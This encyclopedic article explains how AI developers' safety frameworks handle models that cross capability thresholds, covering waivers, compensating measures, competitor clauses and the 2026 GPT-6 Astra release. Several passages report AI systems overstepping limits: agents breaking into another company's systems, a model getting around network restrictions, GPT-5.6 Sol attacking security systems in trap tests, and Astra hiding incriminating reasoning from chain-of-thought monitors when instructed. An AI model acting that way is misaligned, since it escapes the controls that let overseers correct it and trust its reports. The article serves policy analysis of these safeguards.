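# Exceptions and waivers to AI developers' deployment safety thresholds

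## What happens when a model crosses a safety threshold

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer commits to certain protections before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks mostly address severe dangers. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

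Most frameworks center on an if-then rule. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must not release it until certain protections are in place. A company can make this promise early, while its models are still fairly harmless, because the promise restricts it little until a model meets the condition. The promise is harder to keep once a model meets the condition, the protections aren't ready, and the company still wants to release the model.

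### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

People can easily confuse the danger a rule addresses with the test a developer uses to look for it, or with the protections that follow.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe it by what people could do with the model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, is typical. A model reaches it if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require letting novices try to build a weapon.

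Developers therefore use evaluation triggers, which are test results they treat as signs that a model may have reached the threshold. A trigger might be a score on questions about laboratory work, or the outcome of a trial in which novices plan a task with and without the model. Fixed tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its prespecified tests in October 2024, in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). From then on, its staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In the same revision, Anthropic turned one threshold, for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, into a "checkpoint", which worked much more like a trigger. Reaching it prompted more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically required stronger protections.

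Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must put the required safeguards in place. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, attempts by testers to break the protections, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI instead sets a standard, promising protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so someone must judge how much residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards) is acceptable. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison that there was no consensus on this.

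A developer may find early evidence that a model has crossed a threshold before concluding that it has, as OpenAI did with its model Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed the model did meet it. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only after reaching this conclusion, and it was the company's first model to receive that designation.

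A developer can judge that it has crossed a threshold based on what it expects from future models, without relying on a test of its current one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company did this in November 2026 for its threshold on AI-accelerated research. The day before that determination, Anthropic had written in the document accompanying its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the definition covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects.

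### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has the companies undertaking to:

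- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- develop and deploy further only if they assess that residual risks would stay below those thresholds;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last pledge is strong, but the commitments are voluntary. Each company assesses the residual risk itself, and the signatories may let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

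Four more companies have joined since, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain both. Magic's has thresholds but no condition for halting deployment, while Naver's has such a condition but no thresholds. All twelve include a provision for updating the policy.

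The count also predates a change at Anthropic, the company that began this practice. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still has thresholds, but much of what should happen when a model crosses them is now a recommendation to the industry rather than a commitment of its own.

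### An invented model, from test to decision

Suppose a developer has a model called Heron (both are invented). The developer's framework has one rule on biology. If a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, the developer must not sell it until every product through which outsiders use it has a filter against such requests, and testers cannot reliably get round that filter.

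Heron first takes an automated test on laboratory troubleshooting. Trained biologists score about 60% on it, and the developer uses that score as its evaluation trigger. Heron scores 71%, which so far only requires the safety team to examine the model more closely.

The team then recruits forty novices. Half plan laboratory tasks with Heron and half with a search engine. The Heron group does better, but with twenty people in each group it is hard to tell by how much, and two outside biologists who read the plans disagree about whether the help would matter in a real laboratory. The team reports that it cannot show that Heron is below the threshold and recommends treating the model as if it were above it. This is a precautionary classification, meaning that the developer applies the safeguards because it cannot rule out the danger.

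The filter holds up well in the chat app. But within a day, testers find a phrasing that gets past it on the programming interface, which other companies use to build Heron into their products. The engineers need two months to fix this, but the release is two weeks away and the sales team has already told customers the date.

A real developer may have more gates than this, but someone eventually faces the same decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to employee use and then to release.

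### The routes from there

The simplest option is to meet the requirement, either by waiting two months or by releasing Heron only in the chat app, where the filter works. OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

It could also accept a compensating measure, a different protection in place of the required one. Heron's developer might open the programming interface only to thirty companies it has vetted, and have staff read the suspicious traffic every day. Anthropic's running record of changes to its policy (2026) describes a similar plan from October 2024. Some partners, such as safety testers, need the standard safeguards adjusted, and Anthropic would vet their trustworthiness and purpose as a "compensating control". Whether the swap is fair depends on the substitute, since vetting, for example, does little against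 a thief who steals a customer's password.

A waiver is an exception that a named authority grants in advance for one stated case. In Heron's case, the chief executive might sign a document before release that allows Heron onto the interface with the present filter for sixty days and states the reasons and conditions. Anthropic's current policy sets out no such procedure, though a designated officer does make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which is a looser power.

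Sometimes nobody needs to grant an exception, because the framework already has a clause that applies. The most common is a competitor clause, which loosens a developer's duties because of what other developers have done or may do. If Heron's framework has one, and a rival already sells a similar model without a filter, the developer can invoke the clause and release the model.

The developer may instead decide that the threshold was not reached. Management might read the same trial of forty novices, think the effect too small to matter, and overrule the safety team. The rule then never applies. In one close case, in February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Despite this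 finding, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

A developer can get the same result by amending the framework. If it changes "every product" to "every consumer product", Heron complies. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders, saying that the threats behind the standard did not warrant covering them. Amendments can also tighten a rule or accompany new protections. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring was adding about 20% in computing overhead at the time.

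Finally, the developer can release in breach. In that case, Heron goes out on the planned date with the weak filter and without anyone's permission. The breaches Anthropic has admitted are much milder. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so in this case an amendment followed a breach.

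Here, an exception is any permitted departure from what the framework would otherwise require. Some of these routes are formal exceptions, which the framework's own terms allow. Others are exceptions only in effect, because the developer complies on paper but releases the model to the public with less protection than the framework required on the day of the first test.

| Route | Exception in form? | Exception in effect? |
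|---|---|---|
| Meet the requirement | No | No |
| Compensating measure | Yes, if the framework allows substitutes | Only if the substitute protects less well |
| Waiver | Yes, if the framework gives someone the power | Yes |
| Clause already in the framework | Yes, written in advance for a class of cases | Yes, if it removes a safeguard |
| Finding that the threshold was not reached | No | Yes, if the finding is wrong or bends to the release date |
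| Amendment | No | Yes, if it loosens the rule for the model in hand |
| Release in breach | No, since nobody permitted it | The public gets the same model as under a waiver |

Developers sometimes make exceptions in effect without declaring them, and this is not always evasion. Thresholds are early guesses, and some turn out to be wrong. Anthropic dropped its threshold on self-copying because it had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind did not require the stronger protections, and it may well have been right. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one. A waiver is at least signed and gives a reason that someone can check later, whereas a developer that finds its model was below the threshold all along never has to state that it departed from anything.

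### Who can lift the duty

A licence condition is a duty that a regulator attaches to its permission to operate. The operator has to ask the regulator for any relief from that duty.

Heron's developer has no outside body to ask for an exemption. It chose the trigger, ran the trial and wrote the rule, and it can rewrite the rule. This arrangement has decent reasons behind it while the science is young, because the developer knows the model better than any outsider and can correct a bad threshold in days. But if the developer decides the filter isn't good enough, it loses two months of sales and perhaps some customers to a rival. A regulator would not lose those sales. It might be badly informed or too friendly with the industry, and it might still grant an exemption, as regulators do, but somebody other than the applicant would have looked at the case.

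In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Safety frameworks have so far relied mainly on developers' willingness. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Amodei's proposals for legislation would add a requirement by letting regulators block a commercial release, and even internal training or use, if they found the risk unacceptable. Under a law like that, Heron's developer could still argue that twenty novices prove very little, but it would have to persuade someone outside the company.

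## Who approves a release above a threshold

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, management decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. The companies differ mostly in how clearly they identify the people involved and in whether anyone else can block a release.

### OpenAI's approval path

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) names a person or group for most of the steps. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, but it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

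The evidence comes in two reports. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI sets an evaluation trigger for each test in advance. For a model above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, matches each one to a protection, gives evidence of how well the protections work and estimates the residual risk. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

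The framework doesn't name the team that prepares these reports, and in August 2026 there was a dispute over whether that team still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team remained.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and it can first ask for a deeper study, such as tests by outside experts. It then judges the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

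The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the last word within the group. One argument for this arrangement is that a company may need to act quickly and should have one person who answers for the result. But a chief executive who dislikes a recommendation can reject it and appoint different members the following year.

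The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework gives no one else the power to overrule the chief executive. However, a release doesn't need the committee's consent, so unless the committee steps in beforehand, any reversal comes after the public has the model.

OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees can request a summary. For major releases, it also publishes the test results and its own reasons for going ahead, redacted where it thinks necessary. It has no duty to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

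### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of designing and carrying out the policy. Before deciding, they read the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and took comments from inside and sometimes outside the company. If they chose to release the model, they first had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members select some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

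Under that version, the Trust had to receive the decision but did not have to approve it. Similarly, when Anthropic changed the policy itself, the board approved the change after consulting the Trust. The current version, 3.4, keeps the post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, gives more detail on the evidence for a release decision than on who makes it. Google assesses each new frontier model against thresholds called Critical Capability Levels before the model's first outside release. If the model has reached one, staff develop safeguards, test them and write an assessment of the residual risk. They supplement this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about whether the risk is acceptable.

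The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. Google does not identify that function. Its section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but no committee, no officer and nobody who can overrule the result.

Google's rule is firmer than OpenAI's in one respect, since no clause lets executives go ahead without the review. But outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers are independent of the people who want to ship the product. The review applies only to outside releases when the risk is misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but for thresholds on AI research it also covers high-risk use inside Google.

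The February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had a similar gap, as it did not specify who sat on the leadership team that decided on releases. Research and product teams first reviewed the remaining risk, with specialists from other fields where needed. The leadership team then approved the release or asked for more tests or protections. The framework barred the release of any model whose risk stayed "high" until Meta had brought the risk down.

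| Developer and version | Who prepares the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff, team not named | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Board | Two reports, the group's decision and reasoning, and a public account of major releases |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff | Nobody formally, though staff and outside experts comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named; the board and the Trust receive the decision before release | Capability and safeguards reports, the decision and the comments |
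| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Staff, team not named | Not stated | "Appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Residual risk assessment, with a safety case above a Critical Capability Level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields, as needed | A leadership team | Not stated | Risk assessment |

### Discretion in place of waivers

None of these four texts contains a waiver procedure with criteria, a time limit and an approver independent of the people seeking the release. The four companies have no rule for issuing a waiver like Heron's sixty-day one.

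Google comes closest to a waiver rule in a footnote. It may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, when its governance function would accept the residual risk even if the model had reached the threshold. The footnote gives a criterion and an approver of sorts, but the permission has no expiry date, and the approver is the same unnamed function that handles ordinary releases.

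Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim protections that were quicker or simpler to put in place than the required ones, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. The two had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The rule set no deadline for replacing the interim protections with the required ones.

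OpenAI's chief executive has a much wider power to accept residual risk, with no separate criteria and no expiry date. The standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a chief executive who is satisfied with weak safeguards can find that they meet it, without a waiver. Google's standard of "acceptable" risk works the same way. A company needs a formal exception only when its rule is definite enough for people to see when the company departs from it, like Heron's rule that every product must have a working filter.

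### How much OpenAI's wording obliges it to do

Coggins and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* using affordance analysis, a method from the study of design. An affordance is something that an object makes possible or likely for its users. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving but still allows it. They applied the same idea to the framework, examining which actions it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, to see which dangers the framework covers.

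One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of the risks in a catalogue of AI risks, and that it allows the company's chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. The analysis concluded that reducing these risks requires stronger governance than the industry's own rules.

The finding about coverage is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because a framework with a narrow scope can still have strong rules. OpenAI deliberately restricts its framework to harms that meet several criteria, including being severe, measurable and new. It handles other harms, such as political persuasion, under separate policies.

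Safeguards for a model above High, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, "must" be sufficient before release, but the chief executive has the final say on whether they are. The requirement therefore doesn't guarantee any particular protection. It still has some value, because the company has to produce reports and give public reasons that others can criticise.

An affordance analysis covers what a text permits, but a company may be stricter in practice. OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is a better test of the company's practice, because the framework's most demanding rule applied.

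### The Astra decision

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Under the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI must in this case "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by specifying them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework also calls for additional safeguards for models that OpenAI has only forecast will reach Critical.

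In April 2025, OpenAI's framework had no standard for Critical models. Its examples of safeguards were for High models, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. According to Constantin, OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It tightened network access and protection of the model's weights, began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

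Work that met them could continue. This fits the passage about models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, which calls for more safeguards but not a full stop. The instruction to halt did not clearly apply yet, since OpenAI had not found that Astra was at the threshold. If OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical from that day as a precaution, it would have had to stop development or point to a standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

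Other pauses overlapped with this one. OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test. Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI said it paused to harden its training infrastructure, so the pause can't be attributed solely to the rule on Critical models. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls.

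OpenAI held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. These runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for good results, were meant for future versions of Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company's largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

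On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

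Outside testing was less clear-cut. The LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports results from Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results to argue that Astra was below the threshold. It chose the higher classification anyway, which is evidence that it was taking the threshold seriously.

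In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It said safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious users from developing new exploits or attacking hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These requirements are the closest thing to a Critical standard in OpenAI's announcements, which include no passing score or error rate.

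The announcement reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps in very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. The trap tests ran without the cyber safeguards in OpenAI's products, so they measure only the model's own behaviour. The LessWrong commentary argues that Astra probably recognised the traps, which would make its score of zero much less reassuring.

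OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. OpenAI reserved those functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

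OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. This was a weakness because monitors check for misbehavior partly by reading that text. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly under such instructions and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Still, monitoring was one of the main protections on which OpenAI based the release.

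### Whether OpenAI complied

The release appears to comply with the framework, though OpenAI was the judge of that. The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. It lists limiting access to trusted users as one way to control misuse, so the restrictions on cyber functions were an ordinary safeguard. They were not a compensating measure, because OpenAI had no published list of required Critical safeguards for them to replace.

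Whether OpenAI followed the framework during development is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, says that the framework requires safeguards for internal use and that workloads without them stopped until they complied. This is a reasonable account of the framework's passages on safeguards, but it is milder than the table's instruction to halt development until a Critical standard exists. OpenAI never announced a complete halt to Astra's development.

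The answer therefore depends on when OpenAI specified its standard. It may have done so internally by 28 August, since it says it had set "higher bars" for the safety and security of its large training runs. If those bars amounted to a Critical standard, restarting the run complied with the rule. If OpenAI had no such standard when it concluded that Astra was Critical, any further development before it wrote one was in effect an undeclared exception. OpenAI's announcements don't give the date it adopted a standard, so outsiders can't tell whether there was an exception.

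Outsiders can't reconstruct how the release was approved, because OpenAI mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee in its announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September. The group may have recommended the release without reservations, or leadership may have overruled it. According to the LessWrong commentary, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the US government also tested the model and asked for no changes. That offers some outside reassurance about the model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI followed its own procedure.

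### GPT-6.1 Astra and the reviews that followed

OpenAI made a different decision about the next version. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the company had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for doing so.

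OpenAI avoided the need for an exception by waiting. The case also shows that a developer can hold back its own release without a regulator or other outsider vetoing it. This was probably easier than holding back the first Astra would have been, because OpenAI already had a very capable model on sale.

OpenAI stopped more of its work after 20 September, when a research model in training got around the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This showed that OpenAI could stop work across its strongest models, but in August, when it had a model that might be Critical, it had stopped only part of the work.

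OpenAI has since moved some of its approvals earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but the company called that an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

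By November, OpenAI had safety reviews in place between stages. During research, it trains and tests a model in isolated environments without live internet access. At each stage, it assesses whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Isolation and monitoring matter most during training, when the company is least sure how the model will behave. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the products around it.

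Reviewing a model before employees get it can catch a problem while no customers are waiting and there is no launch date to meet. Such a review could have helped Heron's developer, which discovered the flaw in Heron's filter two weeks before the release. But OpenAI has not given the new reviews an independent approver. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Four outside organisations have begun assessing its models and safeguards, but OpenAI still makes the final decision on a release.

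## Clauses that relax the requirements in advance

Even without a waiver procedure, a framework can contain standing clauses that loosen its rules in certain situations. These clauses might apply when a safeguard is not ready, a trusted customer needs a less restricted model, a rival has released something dangerous, or the developer thinks its own model would add little to an existing danger.

A developer writes such a clause before it has a particular model or launch date to protect, which is an advantage. But it can't yet picture the cases the clause will cover, so the wording tends to be loose. The executives who approve releases usually decide whether the clause applies.

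### When a safeguard is not ready

A clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed interim measures to stand in for ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards until those were ready, as long as the measures gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic uses ASL-3 safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons and to keep criminals from stealing model weights.

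For example, Anthropic could block the model's answers on a dangerous subject, pass questions about it to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it could move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that affected customers least.

Heron's developer could use a clause like this to refuse every biology question on its programming interface while engineers repaired the filter. This would annoy the laboratories that pay for Heron, but the public might lose no protection, because blocking all biology questions is easier to get right than separating weapons questions from vaccine questions.

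Under the same clause, if no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one until the safeguards were ready. If the concern was theft of the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic would also pause training of any model at least as capable as this one until the company met the ASL-3 security standard. It expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

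On paper, this clause barely relaxed the requirements, because the substitute had to be as good as the original. Its weakness was that management judged whether the substitute met that standard, and the clause didn't require the company to publish its plan.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced this approach. The company now describes its protections in a public Risk Report every three to six months, then either keeps to that description or reports noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. It should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk, but this doesn't apply to temporary changes. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but the new reporting rule requires it only to explain a temporary gap afterwards, rather than provide an equally good substitute as before.

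### When a trusted customer needs more access

Safeguards against misuse also hinder people with good reasons to ask dangerous questions, such as vaccine researchers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company reduce safeguards for trusted users if it set criteria for when this was appropriate and showed that other controls gave equivalent assurance. These controls could include vetting the users, securing their access, monitoring them, keeping logs and preparing for incidents. Anthropic documented its safeguards in an internal report and published a summary when it released a model.

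Version 3.0 keeps exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. Such exemptions seem fairly routine. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the writing of version 3.0, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the safeguards created many tasks across the company, including deciding on customers' requests for exemptions. He was giving his own views.

OpenAI treats limited access as an ordinary safeguard that needs no exception, but it has to argue that the people who get the model won't use it in a way that risks severe harm.

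This is the easiest of the clauses to defend, because the danger of misuse depends on who has the model. But it works less well when the customer is a company that resells access. If Heron's developer vets thirty companies and each builds Heron into a product with ten thousand users, the developer has vetted none of those 300,000 people. Version 2.2 partly addressed this by requiring Anthropic to document how a model would meet its criteria inside a partner's systems.

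Vetting customers also doesn't help much if the model itself causes the harm. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues harmful aims of its own, because an honest customer could use such a model without knowing it is misaligned.

### When a rival releases first

METR suggested a competitor clause when it introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, quotes the clause. It would let a developer continue if it believed that the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

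Anthropic's clause started narrow and became broader, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy removed the emergency requirement, and the clause then covered any developer that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

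Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival developer posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The policy set no minimum for the lowered safeguards.

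OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, does set a minimum. It applies when another leading developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, whereas Anthropic's clause also covered a rival that was merely on track to do it. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area if it:

- assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
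- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose Heron's developer has this clause, and a rival is selling a similar model with no filter. The developer must first confirm that the rival's model is dangerous enough to trigger the clause. That could be hard, since its own trial of forty novices couldn't establish whether Heron was that dangerous. If it succeeds, it can argue that would-be attackers already have the rival's model, so releasing Heron changes little. It then announces the adjustment and releases Heron on the planned date with the faulty filter, because a faulty filter still protects more than none.

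OpenAI's clause therefore limits a race to the bottom, though the minimum it sets is only as high as the rival's standard. If every developer had the clause, none could use it to drop below the least careful company, but all could end up just above that company's standard.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision when OpenAI doesn't invoke its competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A dangerous release elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI's existing plan look sufficient, and OpenAI would have no formal adjustment to announce. OpenAI doesn't explain how this ordinary review fits with the clause's conditions.

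### Counting only the risk a model adds

Competitor clauses rest on a more general argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. Absolute risk also includes the risk that was already there. A developer making this argument says that its release is acceptable because it adds little risk, even if the total is high.

The argument is strongest when one model can replace another. If anyone can already get detailed help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, withholding a second model that gives the same help prevents almost no harm. It still costs the developer sales and denies honest users a useful product.

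This argument becomes a problem when several developers make it in turn. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and five developers each plan to release a model that adds 2 percentage points. Each developer's rule allows its model to add at most 3 points to the risk that exists on the day of release.

| Release | Risk before | Risk added | Passes the 3-point test? | Risk after | Total rise |
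|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2 points | Yes | 3% | 2 points |
| Second | 3% | 2 points | Yes | 5% | 4 points |
| Third | 5% | 2 points | Yes | 7% | 6 points |
| Fourth | 7% | 2 points | Yes | 9% | 8 points |
| Fifth | 9% | 2 points | Yes | 11% | 10 points |

All five developers measured correctly and followed their own rules, yet the total rose by 10 points, more than three times the increase any of them would allow from a single model. One developer could produce the same result by releasing five models in a row.

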